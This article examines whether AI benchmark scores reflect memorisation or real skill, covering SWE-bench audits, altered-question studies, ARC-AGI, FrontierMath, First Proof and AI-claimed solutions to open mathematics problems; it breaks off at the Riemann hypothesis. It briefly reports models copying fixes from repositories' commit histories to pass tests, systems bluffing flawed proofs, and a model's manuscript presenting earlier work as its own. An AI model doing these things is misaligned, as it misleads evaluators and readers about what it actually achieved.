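OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark from the data company Scale AI. In its own probes, OpenAI had found fewer and milder signs of contamination in that benchmark, and no model had reproduced a complete solution word for word. But scores on SWE-bench Pro also rose quickly, with the best result on its 731 public tasks going from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

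OpenAI withdrew the recommendation on 8 July 2026, according to The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated filter had flagged 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents then examined these, with a researcher making the final decision, and judged 200 of them broken (27.4% of the benchmark). Human engineers, five to a task, put the number at 249 (34.1%). OpenAI settled on an estimate of about 30%. In one broken task, the examples in the description had one space at the start of a line, while the hidden tests required two.

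A score of 80.3% is about 587 tasks. The agents counted only 531 sound tasks and the engineers 482, so the best model must have passed at least 56 broken tasks by the agents' count, or 105 by the engineers'. Some broken tasks were easier to pass because their tests were too weak to catch an incomplete solution. The agents found this fault in 30 tasks (4.1% of the benchmark) and the engineers in 69 (9.4%). Even if the model passed all of these, it must also have passed at least 26 tasks with other faults by the agents' count, or 36 by the engineers'.

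The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories, which record every later change to the code. This kind of cheating requires no memory of the training data, and testers can prevent it. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page notes that the research group deletes the later history and blocks internet access when it runs that older benchmark.

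The faults do not explain the whole rise. Even if the earlier model failed all 249 of the tasks that engineers considered broken and the later one passed them all, that would account for only 34 of the 57 points, and the other 23 would have to come from sound tasks. The audit cannot show how much of the gain on sound tasks came from better programming and how much from newer training data.

*Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) proposes that every leaderboard come with an audit trail, including checks for leaks and a second score on any cleaner subset of the tasks.

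### Whether models needed the answers

Anthropic ran a similar test on Mythos Preview, using another Claude model to compare every solution with the original programmers' version and estimate the probability that it came from memory. Removing the tasks with suspicious solutions shrank each of three SWE-bench benchmarks by 8–15%. Mythos Preview had led the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 by 13.1 points on SWE-bench Verified and 24.4 on SWE-bench Pro, and its lead fell by at most 3.5 points after the removal. In one case, Mythos Preview worked out, built and tested its own solution before it seemed to recall the original.

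However, comparing solutions can wrongly suggest that a model remembered an answer, or that it didn't. *BenchChecker* (Wu, He and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model may arrive at the original solution because the bug report suggests it, or may remember the idea and write it in different code. The second possibility also limits the evidence in *SWE Atlas* (2026), a newer coding benchmark whose developers found that successful solutions bore little resemblance to the reference code.

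Wu and colleagues look for contamination in the projects' public history instead. They first test whether a model can complete distinctive fragments of a project's code, which would suggest that it trained on the project. They then check whether the solution to each task was still in the project's code at the model's training cut-off, in which case the model probably saw it. The highest-scoring system in their study solved 394 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks (78.8%), but 130 of the 174 tasks that passed this check (74.7%).

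The 174 tasks included a larger share of difficult ones, which explains more than half of that small drop. If the system had kept its original success rate at each level of difficulty, it would have scored 76.3% on them. The researchers emphasise larger drops on tasks that would take a person one to four hours. On those, the system's score went from 19 out of 42 to 9 out of 25, when its original rate would have given about 11 of the 25. That difference is too small to show much on its own, although all ten leading systems had similar drops. Across all tasks, the relative drop was 42.5% for a model from 2023 and 5.2% for one from 2025.

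Chen and colleagues tested more directly whether models depend on familiar material. They renamed the projects' files and functions, rearranged code and reworded the bug reports, without changing what the programs did. The share of SWE-bench Verified tasks solved by the four models they tested fell by 6.0 to 14.4 percentage points. Rewording the reports made little or no difference, while renaming alone lowered the scores of three models by 6.0 to 7.4 points.

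The disguise might have made the tasks harder, so the researchers also tried it on 110 tasks created after the release of GPT-5.4-mini, one of the models. The model solved 19 with or without the disguise. This supports their explanation, but the sample is small. On SWE-bench Verified, the disguise had reduced the same model's successes by about a quarter, and the same drop here would have been only four or five tasks.

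Familiar names also let a model use legitimate knowledge of a program. A programmer who has used Django for years finds a bug in it faster than in an unfamiliar program, even without having seen the fix. In one Django task, a model needed 37 actions with the original names and 217 with disguised ones, but it submitted the same solution both times. The familiar names saved it a lot of searching, but it could solve the task without them.

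Anthropic found even clearer evidence that a model can be trained on answers without relying on them in its tests with CharXiv, a benchmark of questions about charts in scientific papers. It confirmed that most of the question-and-answer pairs were in its training data, then changed 100 of the questions or charts by hand so that the right answers were different. Mythos Preview scored higher on the altered versions than on the originals, and so did the leading models from Google and OpenAI.

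## Scores on altered and newly written questions

A question written after a model's training ended cannot have been in its training data. Researchers can therefore look for memorisation by comparing a model's score on an old test with its score on new questions, or on the old questions with some details changed. They do not need access to the model's data or parameters. They can also use the comparison to estimate how much memorisation raised the score, which they cannot do just by showing that a model recalls a snippet of code.

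### What a gap measures

Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 old questions correctly and 70 of 100 new ones. It may have memorised some of the old answers, or the new questions may be harder. Testing people who have seen neither set can help to show which is true. If they score 75 on the old questions and 65 on the new ones, the model's 10-point drop is about what one would expect without memorisation. If they score 75 on both, memorisation is the more likely explanation.

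The absence of a gap can mislead too. If people score 65 on the old questions and 75 on the new ones, a model that scores 80 on both probably had help from memory on the old set. In general, if *M*₀ and *M*₁ are the model's old and new scores and *P*₀ and *P*₁ are the people's, the estimated effect of memory is

(*M*₀ − *M*₁) − (*P*₀ − *P*₁).

This gives 0, 10 and 10 points in the three cases. It assumes that a change in difficulty affects people and models equally, and it ignores chance. With 100 questions in each set, a model equally good at both would still show a gap of ten points or more about one time in ten.

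An altered question is usually closer in difficulty to the original than a newly written one is, but not always. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners*, gave models the same school mathematics problems in 11 languages and cut off their written reasoning at various points. On a 0-to-1 scale of how early a model reached the right answer, their largest model scored 0.75 in English and 0.38 in Swahili. The model may have memorized the English versions, or it may have understood Swahili poorly.

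Senatorov, Vafin and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Chain-of-Thought*, kept the wording of school word problems from GSM8K but redefined addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, which made memorised answers wrong. Four small models solved only 8–37% of the altered problems, even after fine-tuning on worked solutions. Redefining the operations also makes the arithmetic much harder, so the low scores do not measure memorisation.

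### School problems with new numbers

In 2024 Hugh Zhang and colleagues at Scale AI wrote GSM1k, a set of more than 1,200 new problems in the style of GSM8K. They matched the number of steps in the solutions and checked that people found the two sets about equally difficult. Some models scored up to 8% lower on the new problems, and several families of models did worse at almost every size. The leading commercial models did about as well or only slightly worse. Models that were better at reproducing GSM8K questions tended to have larger drops, which supports memorisation as the cause, but models with clear drops could still solve many of the new problems.

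Later that year, Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple created a benchmark called GSM-Symbolic by turning 100 GSM8K problems into templates and generating 50 versions of each with new names and numbers. Most models did worse on these versions than on the originals. The weakest model's score fell by about nine points, but GPT-4o's fell by only 0.3.

Scores fell much further when the Apple researchers added an irrelevant remark to the problems. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The answer is 190, but some models subtracted the five small kiwis. Scores on such problems fell by up to 65%, by 32% for GPT-4o and by 17.5% for o1-preview, an early reasoning model. School problems rarely include a number that the solver should ignore, so a model with a learned routine would tend to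 use every number. But people also fall for trick questions, and the researchers did not measure how often.

Newer models rarely fail this way on simple text problems. Lan and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math solved 96% of altered GSM8K problems when it could write out its reasoning. For *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) wrote elementary questions in families of four that differ only in details such as names, clause order or picture layout. For families involving arithmetic and rule-following, GPT-6.2 Astra had an estimated 98.3% chance of answering all four versions correctly four times in a row.

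### Contests held after training

Mathematics competitions have new questions every year, written by people with no stake in AI. In March 2025 Ivo Petrov, Jasper Dekoninck and colleagues gave reasoning models the six problems of the USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO) within hours of the problems' release. Contestants must write full proofs, which expert markers grade out of 42 points. Gemini 2.5 Pro earned about a quarter of the points, and every other model earned less than 5%.

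The researchers had found a gap between giving answers and proving them, not between old and new questions. Many people took the result as proof that earlier successes had come from memory, but some of the same models had just done well on another new contest, the 2025 AIME, which asks only for a number. OpenAI's o3-mini scored more than 80% on it. Developers had trained the models with rewards for correct final answers, which a model can earn with a guess or a flawed argument.

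New contests can also include problems that were already online in some form. The computer scientist Dimitris Papailiopoulos searched the web for the 2025 AIME problems and found versions of some of them posted years earlier on question-and-answer sites.

Proof scores then rose quickly. In July 2025 an unreleased OpenAI model earned 35 of 42 points at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal, according to OpenAI's *First Proof submissions*. Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview scored 97.6% on the 2026 USAMO, which was held about two weeks before the company described the model in April. Claude Opus 4.6, released before that contest, scored 42.3%.

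Memorised answers cannot explain these results. Training on near-copies of the problems still might, since olympiad problems come in recognisable types and thousands of past problems have published solutions, which human contestants also use to prepare.

### The ARC-AGI puzzles

François Chollet designed the ARC-AGI tests so that neither stored answers nor practised routines would help much. In the first two versions, each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Every puzzle has its own rule, and the puzzles used for official scores are not public. ARC-AGI-3 replaces the grids with small interactive games that come without instructions, and a player's score depends on how many moves it needs compared with the number people need.

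| Version | People | Early AI score | Later AI score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 (2019) | 98% for a panel, 77% for an average crowd worker | 5% (GPT-4o, 2024) | 96.0% (Gemini 3 Deep Think, February 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-2 (March 2025) | 100% for a panel, 60% for an average participant | 3% (o3, 2025) | 84.6% (Gemini 3 Deep Think, February 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-3 (March 2026) | 100% for a panel | Under 1% (all models at launch) | 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the software (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) |

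A panel score of 100% means that each task was solved by some people, not that a typical person would solve them all. The average human scores are a fairer comparison with a single model.

AI scores fell almost to zero on each new version of ARC-AGI, which looks like shallow generalisation. The o3 model that OpenAI released in April 2025 scored 53% on ARC-AGI-1 and 3% on ARC-AGI-2, a drop of 50 points, while the average person's score fell by only 17 points. The gap suggests that much of o3's skill did not carry over. However, the designers of ARC-AGI-2 deliberately chose puzzles that AI systems found difficult, which explains part of the gap.

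Developers can also train models on puzzles like those in the tests. Before a version of o3 first did well on ARC-AGI-1, OpenAI had trained it on most of the benchmark's public example puzzles. In late 2025 the ARC Prize Foundation noticed that Gemini 3 Deep Think's written reasoning used ARC's numerical codes for colours, which the prompt had not mentioned. The foundation took this as a sign that the model's training data included a lot of ARC material. Training on many grid puzzles can help a model even if each hidden puzzle has a new rule.

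Developers had less time to practise on ARC-AGI-3, which was released only about five months before Astra. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* uses the higher score, 99.9%, to argue that the model has saturated the test. The software used for that score let the model keep its earlier reasoning. This gave it no access to remembered solutions, so the 37-point difference between the two scores reflects how testers ran the model, not what was in its training data. That difference is also a reason not to treat small differences in ARC scores as differences in intelligence.

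### The dispute over FrontierMath

Keeping a test's questions secret does not protect it from people who have access to them. FrontierMath's problems are unpublished, and a computer can check the answers. When Epoch AI announced the benchmark in November 2024, the best models could solve about 2% of it. A month later, OpenAI reported a score of about 25% for o3. Around the same time, the public learned that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark.

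According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI commissioned and owned 300 problems. It had the problems and their solutions, except for a planned set of 50 for which it would get only the problems. Epoch AI needed OpenAI's permission to disclose the company's involvement, and many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems did not know about these arrangements.

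In a reply under the forum post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, Epoch AI said OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train on the material. OpenAI denied using the problems to guide o3's development. The set of 50 problems could not yet confirm the o3 score because it did not exist when the dispute broke out, as bruce pointed out in *bruce's shortform*.

Nobody has produced evidence that OpenAI trained on the FrontierMath problems. But a company can gain from a test without training on it, for instance by trying several versions of a model and releasing the one that scores best. *First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026) also notes that FrontierMath's short, checkable answers make its problems suitable for reinforcement learning. The o3 model that OpenAI eventually released scored only about 10% when Epoch AI tested it in April 2025, although OpenAI had obtained its own figure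 with a different version and more computation.

Later results better indicate whether OpenAI's access to the problems mattered. Epoch AI withheld 20 of the 48 problems it used to score models on Tier 4, a harder set that OpenAI also commissioned. In January 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro solved 10 of those 20 but only 5 of the 28 that OpenAI could see. Memorisation would have produced a higher score on the problems OpenAI could see. The withheld problems may have been easier, but the result makes a large advantage from access unlikely.

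The benchmark also contained many errors, and a new version in June 2026 addressed them in 42% of the problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026). The changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) lists 135 corrected problems and 12 deleted ones, out of an original 350. Such errors can expose memorisation, because a model that had learned a faulty answer would repeat it, while one that solved the problem would give a different answer from the key.

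OpenAI reports that Astra scored 98% on the corrected Tier 4, so the model missed about one problem. It must have solved nearly all the remaining withheld problems and nearly all of the 12 corrected ones. The withheld problems are better evidence, because OpenAI may have received the corrections before it finished the model. The funding arrangement can explain very little of a score this close to 100%, though it was a good reason to distrust the o3 score in 2024.

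### Unpublished physics calculations

*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) uses 50 problems that experts in theoretical physics supplied, with answers that were not publicly available. A leading specialist could solve a typical problem in about a day or less. The researchers converted the answers into numbers that were hard to guess and ran five AI systems once each, with and without web search.

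| Model | With web search | Without web search |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49 | 46 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46 | 46 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34 | 31 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 27 | 25 |
| GLM 5.3 | 21 | 26 |

The researchers initially marked several more of Astra's answers wrong. When they consulted the contributors, they found subtle errors in the experts' solutions, and in every such case the corrected solution matched Astra's. A model repeating a leaked solution would have reproduced the expert's error, so these cases are stronger evidence than the score of 49 that Astra had not memorized the answers.

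Chandra and colleagues cannot entirely rule out leaks, because some contributors had used AI tools to solve their problems. They also describe the problems as "turn-the-crank" research, in which a physicist extends a known result with known techniques. Contributors often wrote a problem by taking a calculation from a recent paper and changing its parameters, so the problem closely resembles the one in the paper.

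Some models relied too heavily on such papers. One problem asked for the four-dimensional version of a black-hole calculation published for five dimensions, and Gemini and GLM applied the five-dimensional formulas unchanged. In another problem, Claude Opus 5.5 used the starting data from a related paper instead of the data in the question. Web search was on, so the models may have looked the papers up rather than remembered them from training. Astra found the related work and adapted it correctly.

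The models scored about the same without web search. Many of the problems require detailed formulas that the prompts did not supply, so the researchers conclude that the models have memorised much of the physics literature. This is memorisation of methods and background, not of the answers. Solving the problems still requires choosing the right formulas and carrying out the calculation, often by writing a program to solve equations that have no exact solution.

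The test does not address the recombination version of the objection. The researchers note that AI systems working alone had not made a notable breakthrough in theoretical physics. In their experience, the systems are poor at choosing interesting problems and at switching to a more tractable one when they get stuck.

### First Proof

First Proof, a project run by research mathematicians, goes further by requiring complete proofs. For its first round, in February 2026, Abouzaid and colleagues took ten questions from their own research. They had solved each one but had never posted the answer online or presented it in a talk. They published the questions, kept the answers encrypted for about a week and invited anyone to try.

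The researchers turned off data sharing for training when they tested questions on commercial models beforehand, but they acknowledged that Google would still keep the conversations for three days and OpenAI for 30. Nobody formally graded this round. OpenAI described its attempt as "a fast sprint" in which people chose the best of a few answers to some problems, so its results do not show what the model could do alone.

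The organisers ran the June round themselves, and about 30 experts graded the anonymised proofs. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) explains that contributors first tried their problems on commercial models with a 30-minute limit. None of those models solved any of the ten problems the organisers kept. The organisers discarded two other candidates because a result in the literature led quickly to the solution. Seven of the ten problems then received a passing proof from at least one of four systems, and the best system solved six or seven, according to Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*.

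The referees saw both copying and invention. The contributor of one geometry problem had already published a paper proving an analogous result. Three systems solved the new problem by translating that proof, and several solutions reused the paper's terminology and even its labels without citing it. The organisers note that this would count as plagiarism in a human submission. On a problem about equations with random terms, one system found a correct proof using a new approach that differed from the human solution and impressed the referees. No system made substantial progress on a problem in metric geometry.

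For the October round, First Proof (2026) tested five systems on ten new problems. It penalised incorrect proofs so that a system would do better to leave a problem blank than to bluff. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery*, in its 2026 account of the results, lists the number each solved:

| System | Main model | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
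| ProofCouncil | GPT-6 Astra, with several others | 9 |
| GPT-6 Astra alone | GPT-6 Astra | 7 |
| MerLean | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol | 4 |
| Siege | Claude Opus 5.5 | 3 |
| Humanize | Kimi K3, an open-weight model | 0 |

ProofCouncil and OpenAI's model each solved two more problems than in June. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) warns against combining the rounds into one success rate, because both the problems and the marking scheme changed.

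The comparison within the October round is more informative because the top three systems all used Astra. Each could draw on whatever Astra had memorised, yet they solved 9, 7 and 4 problems. ProofCouncil calls its models many times and checks their work, which cost $1,888 for the ten problems, compared with $36 for Astra alone. Much of the difference must therefore come from how the systems searched for proofs and checked them. Some may also come from the literature, since all three could search the web, and from the other models that ProofCouncil used.

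Reviewers judged the citations adequate in only four of Astra's ten solutions. Without a citation, it is hard to tell whether an idea came from a paper or from the model. First Proof rules out stored answers about as well as any public test can, but its problems have short proofs that mathematicians had already found with existing methods.

### Elementary questions and consistency

Kelly and colleagues at Google tested models on 544 questions that most people can answer, grouped in 136 families of four. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam rising from them. The researchers wrote the questions between May and July 2026 and kept only those that at least one of several models had failed. They then ran each of 18 models six times on every question. Sixteen of those models came out after the researchers had finished writing.

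The five best models got 96–98% right on single tries. They averaged only 86% on a stricter measure, the chance of being right on all four questions in a family four times each. If a model answers a question correctly in *c* of six runs, its chance of being right in four runs drawn at random from those six is

C(*c*, 4) / C(6, 4),

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* things from *n*. Multiplying the results for the four questions gives the family's score. A model that fails once in 24 runs has an ordinary accuracy of 96% on that family, but its family score is only one third.

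The fall from about 97% to 86% is therefore mostly a result of the stricter measure. If the five models had failed at random, with about a 3% chance on every run, the average family score would have been only 60%. If they had always failed the same few questions, with no more than one in any family, it would have been about 87%, which is very close to the actual figure. The best models are less erratic than the phrase "reliability gap" suggests, because most of their lost points come from a few questions they nearly always get wrong. Across all 18 models, such questions account for roughly half of the shortfall, and occasional slips account for the rest.

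Memorisation could explain a persistent error if the model answers a well-known question instead of the one it was given. In a typical case, the model gives the textbook answer to a famous riddle whose key detail has been changed. The researchers used a language model to classify the wrong answers, and it found either this pattern or acceptance of a false premise in 8% of them, which is less than 1% of all the models' answers. These are failures of the kind that critics describe, but they are too rare to explain most of the errors.

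The classifier attributed 73% of wrong answers to visual perception, and a second language model attributed 72%. The most common problems were misjudging a position, direction or path, and miscounting objects. More than half of the counting errors were off by exactly one, which looks more like a failure to see an object than a remembered answer. Longer reasoning raised Gemini 4 Carbon's family score from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematical and rule-following tasks, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on visual ones.

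Memory may still contribute to some errors that look visual. A model that expects a hand to have five fingers may report five without counting, and the classifier could label that as a miscount. *HumanSightBench* (2026), a set of 2,876 visual questions that people find easy and models find hard, notes that models can partly answer some questions in visual tests from expectations about language, without relying on the picture. Pairing ordinary pictures with equally clear but unusual ones in an experiment could separate errors of memory from errors of vision. For now, poor vision better explains most of the errors, and it counts against a claim of AGI just as much as memorisation would.

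No human score is comparable to the 86%, because nobody asked people to answer the same family of questions 16 times. On single tries, the human volunteers got 80.3% of the 315 candidate questions right. The researchers then dropped every question that fewer than three of four volunteers had solved, along with others that failed a quality check. The volunteers scored 90.8% on the remaining 136, still lower than the best models' scores on the full test. The volunteers worked without calculators or other aids and made some slips.

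People and models also did badly on different kinds of question. Among the questions the researchers first considered, people did worst on logical deduction, which models almost always got right, and did well on counting objects and reading text in images, where models were weakest. Across 19 kinds of task, human and model accuracy were negatively correlated (−0.64). The usual way to match old and new tests is to check that people find them equally hard. This result weakens that method, because a change that makes no difference to people can make a question much harder for a model. In one family of spatial questions, 15 of the 18 models failed the same one of four versions, although the researchers had checked that all four followed the same logic.

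## Open problems solved by AI and the published literature

Open problems in mathematics are a strong test of the version of the contamination objection in which models only repeat memorised answers, because a model cannot have memorised an answer that nobody has found. A single success shows that a model can do more than repeat stored answers, though not how often it can. Researchers also don't need to compare the results with those on a matched set of older questions.

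The weak point of this test is confirming that the problem is open. The mathematical literature is enormous, and a solution may be in a paper that no specialist remembers.

### The Erdős problems

In October 2025 Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice president for science, posted that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdös problems" (quoted in Olson, 2025, *OpenAI's 'Breakthrough' Is a Sobering Reality Check*). Thomas Bloom, a mathematician who runs a website listing the problems, called this "a dramatic misinterpretation". The Decoder reported that "open" on his site meant only that he did not know of a solution. GPT-5 had found published papers that he had missed, and Weil deleted the post.

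Howlett (2026), in *AI uncovers solutions to Erdős problems, moving closer to transforming math*, traces the search to Mehtaab Sawhney, a mathematician at Columbia University, who thought that problem 339 looked too easy to be open. He asked ChatGPT, which pointed him to a solution. With Mark Sellke, a mathematician at OpenAI, he then found solutions to nine more problems and partial solutions to another 11. The search gave Sawhney the references he wanted, so finding them was not cheating, but the ten solutions were not evidence that the model could do original mathematics.

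By February 2026, AI tools had helped change the status of about 100 of the site's 1,179 problems to solved, according to a tally started by Terence Tao. Most of this help was still literature search. For example, Google's Gemini found a passing remark in a 1981 paper that settled problem 1089, although the paper's author had not realised that it did. In many other cases, models combined existing theorems into new or better solutions, often in conversation with a mathematician. In at least two cases, a model produced an original and valid proof of an unsolved problem with little human help. The sceptics' description was therefore accurate for most of the cases at that point, but not all of them.

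Even the person who sets a problem can overlook a partial solution that is already public. Martin Hairer, a mathematician who won the Fields Medal, contributed a question to the first round of First Proof. He had forgotten that an archive of old web pages still held a partial proof from his own website.

An open problem stops being a clean test once someone publishes a solution, because later models may train on it. Epoch AI, which has built a benchmark from Erdős problems, proposes excluding any problem solved before a model's training cut-off and comparing models on the rest.

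### The unit-distance conjecture

A more famous Erdős problem asks how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Erdős conjectured that the largest possible number grows only marginally faster than *n*, falling below *n*^(1 + ε) for any fixed ε > 0 once *n* is large enough. The conjecture stood for 80 years, until an unreleased OpenAI model disproved it in May 2026 by constructing sets of points with more such pairs than the conjecture allows. Will Sawin, one of the mathematicians who checked the proof, soon showed that the construction gives about *n*^1.014 pairs.

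The construction treats each point as a complex number, so two points are one unit apart when their difference has an absolute value of 1. Algebraic number theory provides many such differences. According to *A Discovery by Accident?* (2026), the model combined three bodies of work in a way nobody had before, including a technique associated with the number theorists Jordan Ellenberg and Akshay Venkatesh.

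The tools already existed, and in hindsight the approach was straightforward. Melanie Matchett Wood, a Harvard mathematician, told Scientific American that people had probably missed it because they believed the conjecture was true. She thinks the experts who analysed the solution would have found a counterexample if they had spent the same time looking for one. Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto suggested that the model had been lucky to find a case where experts "tried and missed something". Nobody can test Wood's claim now, but both explanations fit the recombination version of the objection.

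### The ten results of August 2026

On 1 August OpenAI announced that an early version of Astra had fully or partly solved ten open problems. The successful attempts would have cost about $2,000 in total at the company's usual prices, according to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. Staff used the model to prepare the manuscripts, and it translated each argument into Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. Quartz (2026) notes that the files contained no "sorry", the word that marks a missing step in Lean.

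A successful check rules out confident nonsense, which had made up most of the AI proofs Litt looked at during the first round of First Proof. It cannot show whether the ideas are new, and mathematicians soon found that several of them had precedents in earlier work.

**A group that is not sofic.** A group is a set of operations that one can combine and undo, such as the turns of a Rubik's cube. The whole numbers, positive and negative, also form a group, in which combining means adding. This group is infinite, but a dial with a million positions approximates it well. Turning the dial by 3 and then by 5 has the same effect as turning it by 8, and the approximation fails only for very large numbers.

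Mathematicians call a group sofic if permutations of a finite set can imitate any finite part of it as closely as they like. Precisely, for every finite set *F* of elements and every ε > 0, it must be possible to assign each element *g* a permutation σ(*g*) of some finite set so that, for all *g* and *h* in *F*,

*d*(σ(*g*)σ(*h*), σ(*gh*)) < ε, and *d*(σ(*g*), σ(*h*)) > 1 − ε whenever *g* ≠ *h*.

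Here *d* is the share of objects that two permutations send to different places. The first condition makes the permutations combine almost as the group's elements do, and the second keeps different elements apart. Mikhail Gromov introduced the idea in 1999. Benjamin Weiss then asked whether every countable group is sofic, and for more than 25 years nobody found one that was not.

Astra found one by assuming that a particular group was sofic and deriving a contradiction. The Rényi Institute (2026), the Hungarian institute where the mathematician Gábor Kun works, sets out the main steps:

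1. A sofic group comes with finite networks that approximate it. Kun had proved that, for groups with a kind of rigidity known as property (T), these networks split after negligible changes into expanders, which are pieces so well connected that nobody can divide them without cutting many links.
2. Astra devised a way to match the separate pieces and extract a single expanding approximation.
3. Kun and Andreas Thom had proved that a good enough approximation on a single expander forces certain neighbouring groups to have good finite approximations too.
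4. Astra chose as the neighbour a copy of a known group, Thompson's group V, that cannot have such approximations. The original group therefore cannot be sofic.

The first and third steps came from work published in 2016 and 2019. The experts who wrote it did not connect the two steps in the following seven years, which is a good reason to doubt that the connection was obvious. Thom called Astra's argument "creative and at the same time elementary". Francesco Fournier-Facio, a group theorist at Cambridge, was stunned at first but found the result less novel once he had studied it as he would a paper written by a human. The argument was useful to both men. MathWorld, an online encyclopedia, cites two papers from August 2026, one by Fournier-Facio and one by Kun and Thom, that construct further non-sofic groups.

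**Packing balls in high dimensions.** In three dimensions, oranges stacked in a pyramid fill about 74% of the space, and no arrangement of equal balls fills more. Mathematicians ask the same question in *n* dimensions, where *n* can be a thousand or more and a ball of radius *r* consists of all lists of *n* numbers whose squares add up to at most *r*². In most dimensions they do not know the densest packing, so they prove upper limits on its density. Astra lowered the best known limit for high dimensions.

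The proof depends on an argument that first appeared in a 2016 paper by Steven Miller of Yeshiva University and a collaborator. Howlett reports in *OpenAI's latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* that Astra's manuscript presented the argument as original. Miller accused OpenAI of "running roughshod" over earlier work and said the pattern pointed to research misconduct. Fournier-Facio was less critical of the group theory paper, which did name the theorems of Kun and of Kun and Thom as its main inputs. He thought OpenAI's mathematicians had done their best to give credit, and he blamed the company's publicity.

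OpenAI originally wrote in its announcement that the problems had "seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade", but withdrew that wording after the criticism. The revised text, which Human Progress reprints, claims only that each result "resolves or makes substantial progress on a long-standing open problem". In the original announcement, OpenAI also accepted responsibility for the proofs' correctness, which Miller was not disputing.

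The missing citation is a serious fault by academic standards, and it means that a model's own write-up is poor evidence of which ideas are original. It gives less support to the contamination objection, because the 2016 paper did not contain the new limit, though Astra may have either remembered Miller's argument or reinvented it.

**Quantum games.** The computer scientist Henry Yuen has given the most detailed account of how one proof relates to earlier work, because the proof started from his own. In the games he studies, two players who share entangled quantum particles answer a referee's questions without communicating. If they cannot be sure of winning one game, their chance of winning *n* games at once should shrink as *n* grows. In 2016 Yuen proved that this chance falls at least as fast as a power of *n*, such as 1/*n*². Astra proved that it falls exponentially, like 0.9ⁿ.

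*OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* (2026) quotes Yuen, who says the proof begins where his paper ended and gets past the limits of his method with techniques that specialists in other fields probably know. A month earlier he had tried GPT-5.5 on the problem without much success. In his post *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, he complains that the manuscript explains routine material at length and then introduces the decisive step as if it were obvious.

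Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, ran an informal check on all ten results. Within a day he had solutions to five from Claude Fable, using a generic prompt and no internet access. By his account, Fable and Astra found essentially the same argument in only one case. If both had been reproducing a solution from some obscure source, their arguments should have matched more often. The psychologist Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of the labs, mocked OpenAI for not trying other models itself. His point weakens the case that Astra was a great advance, but Fable's success makes it harder to dismiss what such models can do.

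None of this gives a success rate. Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, said the company had tried other major problems and failed, but did not say how many.

### The 722 manuscripts of October 2026

On 6 October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by a stronger internal model, the one that had produced the Navier–Stokes proof in September. They reported solutions or progress on 372 problems. This time OpenAI also disclosed the number of problems the model had tried, which was about 4,000, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI maths release*. The rate is

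372 / 4,000 = 9.3%.

Nearly every paper came from one prompt to a single AI agent. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* estimates that an average result took as much computation as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, the company's premium service.

The 9.3% includes partial progress, so the share of problems the model fully solved must be lower. Some of the problems may also have had forgotten solutions, as the ten Erdős problems did. The rate also depends on which problems OpenAI chose, since easier ones would have raised it. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* similarly says of AI mathematics in general that impressive results prove such work is possible, but only a fixed set of problems can show how often AI succeeds.

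Not every manuscript had been checked by computer. The Xena Project, which promotes Lean among mathematicians, said about 45% had Lean code. If those papers were spread evenly over the 372 problems, they would cover about 167, or 4% of the problems tried. OpenAI warned that some of the other papers could contain errors, and it withdrew three within a day. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that a sign error had invalidated one argument, and two further papers relied on the same construction. Those three papers are 0.4% of the release, but mathematicians could not have read the rest in a day.

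One of the October results concerned the Riemann hypothesis, then the most famous open problem in mathematics. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) quotes the Rutgers mathematician Alex Kontorovich: "If a human did this, it would be an instant Fields Medal". The hypothesis itself was proved six weeks later.

### The Riemann hypothesis

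The hypothesis concerns the zeta function,

ζ(*s*) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …,

which mathematicians extend to complex numbers *s* for which the sum itself makes no sense. The function equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. Bernhard Riemann conjectured in 1859 that every other zero has a real part of exactly ½.

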